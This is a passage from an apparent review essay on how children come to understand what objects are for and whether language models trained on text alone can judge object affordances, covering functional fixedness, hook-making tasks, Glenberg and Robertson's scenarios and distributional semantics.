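Kelemen had found signs of the design stance at an earlier age. In her 1999 study, four- and five-year-olds heard about objects made for one job, such as squeezing lemons, and then used for another, such as picking up snails. They tended to say that the object was for the job its maker had in mind. Four-year-olds chose this intended function 61% of the time, compared with 86% for adults. When Tim German and Susan Johnson ran a similar test with five-year-olds, the children chose the two functions equally often. Kelemen and Carey point out that German and Johnson's adults did not strongly favour the intended function at first either, so the objects or stories may partly explain the children's answers.

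The wording of the question matters too. In *A developmental dissociation between category and function judgments about novel artifacts*, Defeyter, Hearing and German (2009) asked children about the function and category of the same new objects. Children named an object according to its maker's intentions only when the other use was idiosyncratic. The researchers conclude that, as children develop, they use different information to judge what a thing is for and what kind of thing it is. If so, laboratories that ask different questions should find different ages.

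In *Was It Designed To Do That?* (2008), three- and four-year-olds who asked about an unfamiliar object were less satisfied when an adult showed them a use that did not account for its structure. They kept asking, even though the object could do what the adult showed them. They may have been looking for the designer's purpose. But a child could also notice, without thinking about a designer, that a use leaves half of an object's parts unexplained.

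Kelemen and Carey conclude that children acquire the full design stance gradually, between about four and six. On their account, a toddler thinks a tool is for whatever its user wants at the moment. A slightly older child thinks the tool has one lasting function of its own, and a child of about five thinks that function comes from the maker.

### When knowing the function gets in the way

Knowing what an object is for can make its other uses harder to find. Karl Duncker showed this in 1945 by asking people to fix a candle to a vertical surface so that it could burn, using tacks, a box and a book of matches. The preferred solution is to use the box as a platform. People found this solution less often and more slowly when the box held the tacks than when it was empty. Duncker called the effect functional fixedness. Even adults find the problem hard. *After a decade of tool innovation, what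 comes next?* (Rawlings, 2022) cites a 2004 experiment in which about three-quarters of the American adults tested failed to solve it.

If functional fixedness comes from a firm idea of what a box is for, children without such an idea should not show it. German and Defeyter (2000), in *Immunity to functional fixedness in young children*, tested this with 60 children aged five, six and seven. The children had to help a small toy bear reach a shelf. They had a box, some building blocks and objects that were no help, such as a coin. A tower of blocks was too low by itself but high enough on top of the upturned box. For half of the children, the other objects lay inside the box, which showed its usual function as a container. For the rest, they lay beside it.

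When the objects were inside the box, five-year-olds who used it as a step took an average of 45 seconds to do so, compared with 114 seconds for six-year-olds and 115 for seven-year-olds. When the objects were beside the box, the older children were faster, and the seven-year-olds took 29 seconds. These averages cover few children, since each group had ten and some never found the solution. But German and Defeyter report similar results from another 100 children. Among the five-year-olds, 64% used the box as a step when it had been full and 65% when it had been empty, compared with 18% and 89% of the seven-year-olds.

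One possible explanation is habit, since seven-year-olds have seen many more boxes full of things than five-year-olds have. Defeyter and German (2003), in *Acquiring an understanding of design*, ruled this out by using tools that no child had seen before, including a stick that lit up a cup and another that set off a buzzer. The children had to push a toy out of a long tube, and only one of the sticks was long enough. When the experimenter hadn't shown what the sticks did, most children of every age tried the right stick first. When she had shown them, 75% of the five-year-olds still tried the right stick first, but only 35% of the six-year-olds and 40% of the seven-year-olds did.

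All 60 children who saw the demonstration had equally brief experience of the sticks, and all could say what the sticks were for. Defeyter and German argue that younger and older children understood function differently. In their view, a five-year-old thinks of a function as any goal a user might have, so she can easily see that a light stick could also be used for pushing. By about six or seven, children think of the function as the tool's typical or intended use, and being reminded of that use keeps them from thinking of others.

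Kelemen and Carey dispute this explanation. Kelemen gave three- to five-year-olds a fixedness problem and a test of the design stance, and did not find that those who reasoned more about design were more fixed. In another experiment by Defeyter, five-year-olds named more unusual uses for things like bricks than seven-year-olds did, but the difference disappeared when the instructions made clear that entirely new uses were welcome. Older children may therefore know the unusual uses but assume that the adult wants a conventional one. Similar instructions would be worth trying in the box problem, because naming uses for a brick is a different task from getting a toy off a shelf.

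The three-year-old who won't crush a cracker with the light-box tool has another tool that works just as well, whereas the five-year-old who stands a bear on a storage box has no other way to reach the shelf. So a child can believe that a tool has a proper function and still use it for something else when the problem requires it. *One Function One Tool?*, a 2021 review, reports that children begin reserving one tool for one job before they show functional fixedness, though no single study had compared the two by similar methods.

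### Choosing a tool and making one

Children recognize a suitable tool years before they can invent it. In *Making tools isn't child's play*, Beck, Apperly and colleagues (2011) adapted a problem that a crow named Betty had solved. A small bucket holding a reward stands at the bottom of a tall transparent tube, and the child has a straight pipe cleaner. The solution is to bend the end into a hook and lift the bucket out by its handle.

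Beck and colleagues offered four- to seven-year-olds a choice between a straight pipe cleaner and a hooked one, and according to Rawlings, about 80% chose the hook. When children had to make the hook themselves, fewer than a tenth of those under five succeeded. Only about half of seven- and eight-year-olds did, and almost a third of eleven-year-olds still failed. Even the youngest children could easily make a hook after watching someone else do it, so poor dexterity doesn't explain the failures. Letting children handle the materials beforehand did not help.

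These children seem to have had all the knowledge they needed. They could tell that a hook would work and they could bend a pipe cleaner, but they did not put the two facts together. *Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans (Pongo abelii)* reports that using a ready-made hook first helped, and most four- and five-year-olds could then make their own. According to the University of Birmingham's *Paper explores children's tool innovation*, the researchers behind that experiment concluded that the hardest part for children may be thinking of the solution.

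Rawlings lists other possible causes but finds none that researchers widely accept. Children may be fixed on the usual uses of pipe cleaners, or they may prefer to wait for someone to show them the answer. Children in more than a dozen countries have consistently done poorly on the task, but it may not measure the same thing everywhere. In one study in the Republic of Congo, children received pipe cleaners two weeks before the test and bent them into necklaces and bracelets. Few of them then solved the hook problem. They could clearly reshape the material for their own purposes, but they may not have understood what the experimenter wanted.

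Children can choose well among ready-made tools much earlier. Kelemen and Carey cite work by Ann Brown from 1990, along with later studies, as evidence that children between one and three take account of shape, rigidity and length when choosing tools for pushing, pulling and crushing. This lets a child transfer a solution to a different-looking tool. A child who has pulled in a toy with a rake can do the same with any long, stiff object that has a suitable end, whatever its colour.

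Young children can also extend a property they can't see from one object to another. In *Detecting blickets*, children learned that certain objects had a new causal power. Even the youngest sometimes grouped and named objects by that power instead of by their looks, and sometimes used an object's name to predict what it could do. They rarely grouped objects by an event that had only happened alongside them, which suggests that they distinguished a cause from an association. But looks still influenced them, and some children wrongly remembered similar-looking objects as having the same power.

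### Four marks of knowing what an object is for

Human knowledge of function has four features that researchers can look for in a language model.

Children can recognize that two objects do the same job even when the objects look different. Names that occur in similar contexts, such as "colander" and "bucket", can mislead a model that has only text, though looks cannot.

Understanding what an object can be used for means attending to the properties that make it work. Toddlers consider a tool's length and stiffness because a short or floppy tool will not pull anything in. Likewise, a model that judges whether a boot can carry water should respond to the position of a hole but not to the boot's colour. People don't always meet this standard, as the three-year-olds with the fluffy cookie crusher show.

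Children learn to distinguish an object's intended use from its other possible uses. A six-year-old can say that an object is a teapot even while somebody waters flowers with it. This ability develops later than the ability to judge whether a tool will work, and researchers still disagree about when it begins. A language model with the same ability would distinguish a bucket's intended use, carrying things, from a possible one, such as turning it over to stand on.

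Children can find new uses for familiar objects, but some uses are harder to find than others. Five-year-olds used a storage box as a step, though most would not have thought of bending a pipe cleaner into a hook. Children can recognize a good tool long before they can invent one, so a model's success at picking a substitute from a list is not evidence that it could have proposed that substitute. Failure to propose a substitute is equally weak evidence that the model cannot identify a suitable one, because most seven-year-olds who did not think to use the box when it was full would probably have thought of it at once if the box had been empty.

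## The case that affordances are learned through a body

A toddler who picks a long, stiff tool to pull in a toy has spent many months pushing, pulling and dropping things. On one view, people learn what objects can be used for from such experience, and draw on it even when they only read about an object. This view is part of a wider movement called embodied cognition, which holds that thinking reuses the brain's systems for perceiving and moving. If this view is correct, a model that learns only from text lacks the experience that teaches people about affordances, and it should make mistakes where nobody has written the answer down.

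### Linking words to things

Glenberg and Robertson (2000), in *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, start from Harnad's symbol grounding problem, in which someone trying to learn a foreign language from a dictionary written only in that language finds only more words they don't understand. They add the philosopher Hilary Putnam's point that a system of relations among symbols can fit many different sets of things, just as one set of equations can describe many physical systems. So even a complete record of how words relate to one another would not settle what the words refer to.

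Glenberg and Robertson argued mainly against latent semantic analysis, which Thomas Landauer and Susan Dumais had presented in 1997 as a theory of how people acquire knowledge. The method starts with a table of how often each word occurs in each of many thousands of passages. A mathematical procedure then compresses each word's row into a vector of a few hundred numbers, so that words that occur in similar passages get similar vectors. A sentence's vector is the average of its words' vectors. Landauer and Dumais thought that people could infer most of what words refer to from experience with words alone. They granted that words must sometimes be connected to reality, and suggested adding columns to the table for pictures with and without rabbits. Glenberg and Robertson replied that the program would first need a way to identify which pictures contained rabbits.

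Their own theory, the indexical hypothesis, describes how someone understands a sentence such as "Jareb stood on the chair to change the light bulb." The reader first links the words to things. "The chair" might point to a chair in the room, or to a mental stand-in that preserves some of what chairs look and feel like. Next, the reader works out what those things afford, such as that this chair will hold a person up. Finally, guided by the grammar, the reader combines the affordances into an action that somebody could carry out, with Jareb on the chair and not under it. If the reader knows that Jareb is a pet fish, this last step fails and the sentence makes no sense.

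Glenberg and Robertson call the last step meshing. They think it works because the reader combines possible bodily actions, and bodies limit which actions go together. A person can sit and eat but can't sit and jump. Goals and customs matter too. A museum chair affords sitting, but visitors know not to sit on it. Abstract symbols have no such limits, since a program can put any symbol next to any other. The hypothesis therefore predicts that people will tell workable uses from unworkable ones even when the words are equally related in text.

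### Shirts, glasses and towels

To test this, Glenberg and Robertson wrote 18 short scenarios with three endings each. In one, Erik has been wading barefoot in a lake and dries his feet with his shirt, his glasses or his towel. In another, Mike is freezing in a strong wind and covers his face with a newspaper, a matchbook or a ski mask. The first object in each set would work but is an unusual choice, the second would not work, and the third is the obvious choice.

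They chose the objects so that latent semantic analysis could not separate the first two. One check compared each ending with the sentence that set the scene, but it was weak because endings that differ by a word or two have nearly the same average vector. They therefore also compared the object with the word that best captured its purpose, such as *newspaper* with *face*. Twenty-four students then rated how sensible each ending was, from 1 (virtual nonsense) to 7 (completely sensible), and how easy it was to imagine. Half gave the sensibility ratings first.

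| Object | Cosine of ending and scene | Cosine of object and purpose | Sensibility, rated first | Sensibility, rated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual but workable (shirt) | 0.42 | 0.06 | 4.32 | 4.84 |
| Unworkable (glasses) | 0.43 | 0.06 | 1.31 | 1.19 |
| Obvious (towel) | 0.43 | 0.25 | 6.10 | 6.52 |

The students easily distinguished the shirt from the glasses, though the cosines were the same. Within each kind of ending, the cosines did not reliably predict which scenarios the students found more sensible. Ratings of how easy a scene was to imagine did predict this, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.96. Glenberg and Robertson take this as a sign that people judge a use by imagining it. But the same students gave both ratings, and someone who has already decided that glasses can't dry feet would probably also say the scene is hard to imagine.

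One objection is that the students simply remembered that people use newspapers against the wind. Glenberg and Robertson reply that they made up uses they themselves had rarely or never come across, and that the near-zero cosines show that the words occur in almost unrelated contexts. This is a fair reply for latent semantic analysis, which was trained on fewer than 40,000 passages, but a much weaker one for a model trained on a large part of the internet, where somebody has surely described drying their feet with a shirt.

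A second experiment used more similar objects. Kate, who is cleaning her kitchen after a party, either scrapes beer stains off a tile on her hands and knees or pokes at a tile with a broom to dislodge some gum. The first action makes sense with *floor tile* and the second with *ceiling tile*, but not the reverse, so neither object was odd in every version. Each of the 40 students saw only one version of a scenario. The average cosines were 0.31 for workable endings and 0.30 for unworkable ones, but the sensibility ratings were above 5 for workable endings and around 2 for unworkable ones.

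The third experiment used verbs that the researchers made from nouns. In one story, Lori's new table slopes because one leg is too short, and she notices a pile of hardcover books. In the other, she is looking for a textbook and bangs her leg on a chair. Both stories end with "She booked the leg." Readers of the first story nearly always understood that she had put a book under the table leg. For verbs like this, which already had another meaning, students' paraphrases matched the intended meaning 96% of the time after a story that made the action workable and 13% of the time after one that didn't. For new verbs, such as "magazined" for swatting a fly, the figures were 96% and 32%. The cosines were again nearly equal. Among the sentences that people understood, those with higher cosines got lower ratings.

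### Why more text was not supposed to help

These results count against one method from the 1990s, and Burgess and Landauer both defended such methods in reply. Glenberg and Robertson wanted to show more generally that no system of arbitrary symbols could distinguish sensible new combinations from senseless ones. They considered several ways such a system might do this.

A program that reasons from stored facts could infer that a matchbook can protect a person's face from the wind, because matchbooks are made of cardboard, cardboard can be recycled into newsprint, and a sheet of newsprint can cover a face. Glenberg and Robertson argue that, with enough facts, a program can link almost any two things this way, so it will reach conclusions that people do not.

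It could instead weigh the facts and accept only combinations that score highly. But facts that usually count against a use can be irrelevant in a particular case. For example, snapping a pencil and ramming half of it through a tennis ball ruins both objects, but the result works as a spinner for a board game.

Finally, the system could hold codes for shape detailed enough to construct an image of the newspaper and try it against the face. Glenberg and Robertson accept that this might work, but say that such codes would no longer be arbitrary, because their structure would follow the object's. This concession matters for language models because it leaves open the possibility that the internal numbers that best predict text also mirror some of the ways shirts differ from glasses, which experiments would have to test.

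### Learning from patterns without names

If word patterns can teach meaning, people should also be able to learn meanings from patterns of unfamiliar symbols. Glenberg and Mehta (2008), in *Constraint on covariation*, tested this with bicycles, scooters, mopeds and motorcycles. They checked 102 real vehicles around a university campus for 29 features, such as being noisy or having a mirror. Students then saw each vehicle as a pattern of highlighted buttons on a screen. The buttons had no names, although headings such as "Hearable features" remained visible. Before going on, the students had to pass two tests on which buttons went together.

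The 43 students who finished had studied for an average of 32 minutes. When asked which of six subjects they had been learning about, only 5% chose two-wheeled vehicles over alternatives such as furniture and mammals. Of 33 students who made educated guesses without studying, 12% chose correctly, which is not reliably different. Glenberg and Mehta then revealed most of the names and asked what the remaining buttons stood for. They counted an answer as correct if it at least belonged to the right class, motorized or human-powered. Students who had studied the patterns did about as well as those who hadn't (50% against 47% for the vehicles, 59% against 53% for the features). In a second experiment, about half of the buttons had names from the start, much as a reader knows most of the words on a page. Studying the patterns still gave no reliable advantage.

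The students may not have learned the patterns very well. To pass each test they needed nine correct answers out of twelve yes-or-no questions. Someone guessing at random would have about a 7% chance of passing on each attempt and about a 45% chance of passing within eight attempts, the average number for the harder test in the first experiment. Glenberg and Mehta acknowledge that they used a single subject and that people may learn patterns better when they aren't trying to. A program can also extract more from billions of sentences than a person can work out from half an hour of flashing buttons. Although the experiments are good evidence that people don't easily learn meanings this way, they are weak evidence that the patterns lack the information.

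Glenberg and Mehta also argue that word statistics match meaning as well as they do because words occur together when they are useful for describing the same things and events. On this view, meaning produces the statistics and not the reverse. They borrow an example from Robert French, who pointed out that a credit card can serve as a fan or a ruler. These uses come from the card's size and stiffness, and past sentences containing *credit card* would hardly suggest them. But if the properties of things shape what people write, then writing is evidence about those properties, and a good enough learner might infer some of them from it. Their account is thus compatible with a model learning that credit cards are stiff and then working out that they make good rulers.

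### What a word's meaning has to do

One can doubt that text is enough without accepting that people understand sentences by simulating actions. In *Word Meaning in Minds and Machines* (2021), Lake and Murphy argued that words connect to the world through concepts, which hold what a person knows about a kind of thing. They wrote that a theory of word meaning should explain how people describe what they see, choose words to suit their goals, follow instructions, understand new combinations of words and change their beliefs because of what they hear.

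Most of these involve affordances. Someone who hears that a speaker had no knife and cut through packing tape with keys understands that keys can sometimes do a knife's job. Lake and Murphy think this takes knowledge of a knife's parts and functions, organized so that a person can tell what would happen if the blade were dull or the handle broken.

They tested something similar with pictures of animals sheltering from the rain under leaves or flowers. An image-recognition program that had identified every ordinary umbrella they showed it failed on all of these. Out of 1,000 possible labels, it ranked "umbrella" 181st in the typical case and never higher than 42nd. Depending on the picture, it ranked labels such as "volcano" or "walking stick" higher. The program had learned from pictures, so a lack of visual input can't explain the failure. It seems to have learned what umbrellas look like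 without learning what makes something work as one.

Lake and Murphy got inconsistent answers when they tested language models. BERT, a Google model from 2018, completed sentences to say that squirrels are mammals but a squirrel is a bird. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, treated rust as more typical of new saws than of ancient ones. Lake and Murphy expected that more data alone would not fix such problems. GPT-3 appeared while they were writing, and they could not test it themselves. They acknowledged that its fluency was impressive but argued that it could continue a story convincingly without understanding it. The particular mistakes they found are now of historical interest, but their list is still useful because it separates abilities that a single score for "understanding" would combine. For example, a model could answer questions about novel uses well and still be poor at choosing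 an action to suit a goal.

### The same scenarios with language models

In 2022, Jones and colleagues gave Glenberg and Robertson's 18 scenarios to three newer models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-3. BERT and RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more training, predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. GPT-3 predicts each word only from the words before it. It is also much larger, with 175 billion adjustable numbers compared with about 340 million in each of the others.

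The main measure was the surprisal of the object's name. If a model has learned that shirts can dry feet and glasses can't, *glasses* should be more surprising than *shirt* in Erik's story. GPT-3 processes the object's name before "to dry his feet", so Jones and colleagues also calculated its average surprisal over the object and the rest of the sentence. For BERT, they also compared vectors, much as the original experiment did.

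Only GPT-3 separated workable uses from unworkable ones. Both of its measures were reliably higher for objects like the glasses, while none of the measures from BERT or RoBERTa showed a reliable difference. GPT-3 had learned from text alone, so its result contradicts the claim that a system without grounding can't make the distinction at all, at least on the scenarios Glenberg and Robertson chose to illustrate it.

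Jones and colleagues then tested whether the models' measures could account for people's judgments. They collected new sensibility ratings from students and kept the data of 123. As before, the students rated workable uses well above unworkable ones, and obvious uses higher still. GPT-3's surprisal for the object explained 13% of the variation (R²) in the ratings of workable and unworkable uses, while whether a use was workable explained 34%. Surprisal mostly missed what people were responding to, since including GPT-3's surprisal only reduced the test statistic for the effect of workability from 45.7, without any model's measure, to 36.8.

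*Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (2022), a workshop report, describes Glenberg's hypothesis that people understand many affordances by simulating the scene through the senses and movement, while models struggle because they have only information about which words occur together. But Jones and colleagues point out that their results fit other explanations equally well. GPT-3 might have lacked innate knowledge of concepts, an ability to reason deliberately, or a mental workspace for holding intermediate results. Developers have since trained models to write out steps before answering, which gives them something like deliberate reasoning and a workspace without a body. Missing perceptual information could also explain the results, since Johns and Jones reproduced the human pattern on these scenarios in 2012 by adding people's descriptions of how things look and feel to a text-based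 model.

The comparison also put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Surprisal partly reflects how often people mention such an event, whereas the students judged directly whether the sentence made sense. People asked to guess the next word might not favour *shirt* over *glasses* by much either. So the gap between 0.13 and 0.34 may partly reflect the difference between predicting words and judging uses.

GPT-3's success is weaker evidence of inference than it seems, because several of the uses are probably in its training text. Glenberg and Robertson also printed some of the scenarios in their article and put the full set on a public website, so GPT-3 could have learned from the test itself. Eighteen scenarios are too few to tell whether the model did better on the uses that people are less likely to have described.

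Nobody seems to have published results for the same scenarios on models from 2025 or 2026. Current models would very likely say that a shirt dries feet better than glasses do, but the scenarios have been in print for more than two decades, so they can no longer show how a model arrives at its answer. Tests based on surprisal also need to distinguish novel uses that work, which are improbable, from uses that don't work, which are often impossible. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) reports that language models' predictions do not reliably separate improbable events from impossible ones. A model might still draw the distinction correctly when asked whether a use would work.

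### Whether imagining a scene is understanding it

The evidence from people for the embodied view goes beyond ratings of newspapers and matchbooks. Weiskopf reviews much of it in *Embodied cognition and linguistic comprehension*. After reading about an egg in a skillet, people respond faster to a picture of a broken egg than to one of a whole egg. After reading "Andy delivered the pizza to you", they press a button faster if they have to move their hand towards themselves. Reading thus seems to call up images and movements.

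Weiskopf accepts these findings but denies that they show what understanding is. Perhaps a reader first forms an abstract representation of what the sentence says, in a code not tied to any one sense. If people form their intentions to move in the same code, a sentence about something coming towards them would make a movement in that direction easier. Images and motor plans would then typically result from understanding, but a reader could understand the sentence without them. Weiskopf also warns against confusing what a representation is about with what it is made of. Just as a sentence about a loud noise need not be loud, a thought about throwing a ball need not consist of instructions to the arm.

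His distinction applies to the glasses too. A student who rates the sentence about Erik's glasses as nonsense must understand that it describes a man rubbing his wet feet with his glasses, because that is what the student objects to. The ratings therefore measure whether people think a use would work, which is a further judgment about a sentence they already understand.

Brain recordings have the same limitation. *Influence of Object Affordance on Action Language Understanding* (2025) found that while people processed language about actions, an object's affordances strengthened the influence of a brain region involved in planning movements on a region in the parietal lobe. This supports the idea that the brain's movement systems take part, but it doesn't show whether people need them to understand the sentence or judge the object's use. Jones and colleagues suggest testing this more directly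 by keeping those systems busy with another task, or limiting people's experience with an object, and seeing whether their judgments about its uses get worse.

The best reply to Weiskopf may be to give up the claim that simulation is part of understanding sentences and keep the claim that it explains how people judge what objects can be used for. A reader who has formed an abstract representation of Erik drying his feet with his glasses must still recognize that this won't work. Glenberg and Robertson's argument about the matchbook suggests that a chain of general facts would be a poor way to recognize it, whereas someone who imagines pressing smooth lenses against wet skin can see the problem at once.

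The narrower view is also the one that matters for language models, but it is a claim about how people make these judgments. Showing that they can't be made any other way would take a further argument, and GPT-3's partial success suggests that they can. Even for people, the explanation is incomplete. Glenberg and Robertson acknowledge that their hypothesis leaves open how a reader gets from a mental image of an object to what the object affords.

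## The case that text already carries knowledge of affordances

Readers can tell that a shirt will dry wet feet and that a pair of glasses will not. On a rival view, a program could learn this from text alone, because what people write about objects reflects their experience with them. Shirts soak up water and glasses don't, so people write about shirts soaked with sweat, and about wringing shirts out and hanging them up to dry. They write much the same about towels. A program that reads enough such sentences might learn which objects can dry things.

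Landauer (1999), in *Latent Semantic Analysis (LSA), a disembodied learning machine*, defended this view against the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, who holds that thinking consists of perceptions and re-enactments of them. Landauer replied that vectors learned from text contain information about perception, emotion and intention because they derive from how "living, feeling humans use words to describe experience". The way writers use *mauve*, for example, reflects much of what they learned by seeing mauve things. *Embodiment versus memetics* argues more cautiously that bodily experience may have been the origin of most meaning but is no longer the only way to access it.

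The psychologist Max Louwerse proposed in 2007 that language reflects perceptual information so well that people often rely on word patterns. *Building semantic memory from embodied and distributional language experience* (Davis and Yee, 2021) describes one of his tests. People respond faster to the word *attic* at the top of a screen and to *basement* at the bottom. Supporters of embodied cognition had taken this as a sign that readers picture a house. But *attic* also usually comes first in sentences that contain both words, and Louwerse found that the usual order of the words predicted people's speed better than a measure of where the things are usually located.

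Readers may still sometimes picture the house. Davis and Yee suggest that people use word patterns as a rough substitute when they respond quickly, and simulate the scene in more detail when they have time or are looking at pictures. Still, the order of the words reflects the fact that attics are above basements, even though few people have reason to write it down.

### What people do not write down

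The main objection to this view is reporting bias. In 2013 Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme compared how often various events are mentioned in a very large body of text, and found that murder comes up far more often than blinking. A program that estimated how often events happen from how often text mentions them would wrongly rank murder as more common than blinking.

This bias especially affects affordances. People rarely write that a racket can't carry water, because nobody would try it, and they rarely write about workable uses that nobody has needed. Impossible and untried uses are therefore equally absent from text, so a program that only counted mentions could not tell them apart.

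Defenders can answer that many sentences together may imply a fact that none of them states. For example, many mentions of soaked shirts may imply that shirts absorb water. Experiments can test whether models learn unstated facts this way, and one early result was mixed. Vered Shwartz and Yejin Choi found in 2020 that language models estimated the likelihood of common but seldom mentioned events better than simple counts did. But the models also overestimated very rare events, which worsened part of the bias in what people choose to write about.

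### Learning about words that a passage does not contain

The best early evidence that text can teach more than it states comes from vocabulary. Landauer and Dumais (1997), in *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, noted that American seventh graders learn between 10 and 15 words a day, mostly from reading. But in studies of reading, children got only about one more word right on a later test for every 20 paragraphs they read. At that rate, a child who reads fewer than 50 paragraphs a day should learn fewer than three words from them. Children seem to be learning words that they did not come across that day.

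Landauer and Dumais attributed this to the compression step in latent semantic analysis. The program has only about 300 numbers for each word, so it has to fit the whole vocabulary into one shared space, and each new passage also slightly shifts the positions of words that aren't in it. A passage about flasks can therefore improve the program's representation of *thermos*. If the program kept a separate column for every passage instead, a new passage would change only the records of the words in it.

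They compare this to a frame made of three beams. If bolts join only two corners, the beams can swing freely. A third bolt closes the triangle and fixes all three angles, although no single bolt fixes any angle by itself. In the same way, thousands of weak relations between words may together determine something that none of them determines alone. This would also explain why small experiments with artificial languages might miss the effect.

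To measure this indirect learning, Landauer and Dumais trained the program on about five million words from an encyclopedia and tested it with multiple-choice questions about synonyms. They then estimated what a simulated schoolchild who had already read 25,000 passages would gain from one more paragraph. Each word in the paragraph added about 0.0007 words to her vocabulary, or roughly 0.05 for a paragraph of 70 words. Small improvements in her knowledge of words not in the paragraph added another 0.15. That makes 0.20 words per paragraph, or about ten words a day if she reads 50 paragraphs a day. About three-quarters of the learning therefore came from text that did not contain the word.

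The program did this without using word order or grammar, and it treated a plural as unrelated to its singular, handicaps that a child does not have. Landauer and Dumais infer that the language people encounter contains enough information for them to learn the vocabulary that such tests measure.

However, a program that can choose synonyms may not be able to judge what objects can be used for. It could learn that *colander* is closer to *sieve* than to *ladder* without learning whether a colander will carry water. Landauer and Dumais accept that people know things about words that similarity does not capture, and leave open how much of this their method could learn. They think learning from words makes it easier to connect a word with the world later. A child who has heard that rabbits are furry, fast animals with ears needs to see only a few rabbits to connect the word with the right thing.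 People can also use a word sensibly before making that connection. For example, many well-read adults know that the Buddha sat under a banyan tree without knowing what a banyan looks like.

### Replies to the embodied critics

Glenberg's scenarios directly challenged this programme, and its defenders blamed the method or the test rather than a lack of information in text. In one scenario, a camper fills an old sweater with leaves to make a pillow. Latent semantic analysis gives each word one vector, which represents its usual meaning, and the usual meaning of *sweater* is little help here. Landauer admitted that the method has no way to form temporary meanings, such as those of new metaphors, and he thought that scenarios like this one exposed only that gap.

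He concedes a good deal in this reply, since using an object in a new way nearly always involves such a temporary meaning. But he also attributes the failure to the program, which leaves open whether a better program could succeed with the same text. Models such as GPT-3, which give a word a different vector in each context, are the kind of program he needed.

Curt Burgess, who had helped develop a similar method that counts words within a moving window, raised two further objections in *Theory and operational definitions in computational memory models* (2000). He argued that Glenberg and Robertson had judged the models by a standard they did not apply to their students, because the students had a lifetime of relevant experience and the models had no experience appropriate to the test. He also argued that methods such as latent semantic analysis are theories of how people store knowledge,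 so one shouldn't fault them for lacking a process that uses it.

The complaint about experience was reasonable and testable, since it implied that a model trained on much more text should do better. GPT-3's partial success on the same scenarios fits that prediction, though GPT-3 differs from the older methods in much more than the amount of text. The distinction between storage and process protects the older methods from refutation, but if they don't describe how people judge a new use, they can't explain how people tell shirts from glasses either.

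Landauer went further and predicted that adding sensory input to his program would make only a small difference, "given how well it does already". The program did well on vocabulary tests, multiple-choice exams and essay grading. But these results are a poor reason to expect it to do well on affordances, because the tests mostly cover things that people write down.

### Passing features from one word to another

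In 2012, Brendan Johns and Michael Jones built a model that shows how a program might learn a property or use that no text mentions. They started from lists of features, which researchers collect by asking people to write down what is important about the thing a word names. For *table*, people write that it has four legs, for instance, or that it is used for eating. The more people mention a feature, the higher its score. These lists cover only a few hundred words, and Johns and Jones wanted to fill in features for the rest.

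They assumed that words used in similar ways in text name things with similar features. Silberer and Lapata (2012), in *Grounded Models of Semantic Representation*, give the formula for the inferred features of a word $p$ that has none:

$$\mathbf{p}_{\text{inf}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{t}_i \cdot \text{sim}(\mathbf{t}_i, \mathbf{p})^{\lambda}$$

Here $\mathbf{t}_i$ is what the model has stored about another word, including its feature scores, and *sim* is how similar the two words are in text, for example their cosine. The new word gets a share of every other word's features. More similar words contribute more, and the exponent $\lambda$ controls how much more. Because most cosines are well below 1, raising them to a higher power shrinks the small ones most, so the closest words have most of the influence.

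Suppose that people have listed features for *bucket* and *tennis racket* but not for *rubber boot*. *Bucket* has a score of 0.5 for "is watertight", and *tennis racket* has a score of 0.5 for "has strings". On the invented counts, the boot's cosine is 0.40 with the bucket and 0.41 with the racket, so with $\lambda = 1$ it gets about 0.20 for each feature. The model correctly gives the boot some score for being watertight, but wrongly rates it as just as likely to have strings.

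Adding more words can correct this mistake. Suppose that *raincoat* also has a score of 0.5 for "is watertight", and that its cosine with *rubber boot* is 0.70. The boot's score for being watertight rises to about 0.55, while its score for strings stays at 0.20. With $\lambda = 3$, watertightness scores about six times as high as strings. This doesn't require a sentence stating that boots are watertight, or a person to list that property.

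Johns and Jones then ran the procedure a second time, including the features inferred in the first round. This let a word gain features from another word whose own features had all been inferred. It is a plausible account of how people could learn about things they have never encountered. Davis and Yee give the example of someone who knows coffee well but has never had tea. If people talk about the two drinks in similar ways, this person can infer that tea is hot and comes in a mug.

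Johns and Jones tested the model on affordances with items like Glenberg and Robertson's. For "Hang the coat on the ...", the obvious object was a rack, the unusual but workable one was a vacuum cleaner and the unworkable one was a cup. Johns and Jones calculated the cosine between the inferred features of the action word, such as *hang*, and those of each object, without having the model process whole sentences. On average, the obvious objects scored highest, the unusual ones next and the unworkable ones lowest, the same order in which people rank them.

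Davis and Yee conclude that a model based on word patterns can recognize affordances when it also has perceptual data. In this case, though, the data were facts that people wrote down because a researcher asked them to, which are often the obvious facts that reporting bias keeps out of ordinary writing. Such lists also contain functions, such as "used for eating", so the model may have received part of the answer. The experiment shows that a model can use similarity in text to extend knowledge from a few hundred words to many others, but not that ordinary text supplies that knowledge. Modern training text may supply some of it, because dictionaries, children's books and product descriptions state obvious facts.

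Spreading features also tends to lose what is distinctive about an object. Silberer and Lapata print some of the features the method infers for *apple*. The method gives "is round" a score of 0.02 and "has fangs" about a thousandth of that, which is sensible. But it gives "is crunchy" only 0.0008, although people's score for crunchiness is higher than their score for roundness in the printed sample of listed features. Most fruits are round and few are crunchy, so the words most like *apple* probably had low scores for crunchiness. Like other forms of similarity transfer, the method is least reliable for objects such as the colander, which differ from similar objects in the property that a use requires.

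### Asking word vectors what to do with a sword

Johns and Jones added feature lists to text. In *What can you do with a rock?* (2017), Fulda, Ricks and colleagues tried to extract affordances from word vectors learned from Wikipedia alone. They wanted to help a program play text adventure games, in which the player reads a scene description and types commands such as "open mailbox". A program that tries every verb with every noun wastes most of its moves.

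Their method relies on a known regularity of such vectors. If one takes the vector for *king*, subtracts *man* and adds *woman*, the result is close to *queen*. Fulda and colleagues reasoned that the step from a noun to a suitable verb might be similar for many nouns. They took 15 pairs, including "sing song", "drink water" and "open door", and averaged the differences between verb and noun:

$$\mathbf{a} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} (\mathbf{v}_i - \mathbf{n}_i)$$

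To find out what one can do with an object, they added $\mathbf{a}$ to the object's vector and looked up the nearest verbs. For *sword*, these included *wield*, *unsheathe*, *duel* and *behead*. When they counted which verbs occur near *sword* in Wikipedia, the list included *have*, *make*, *use* and *be*. The vectors thus held more specific information about swords than the raw counts, although both came from the same text.

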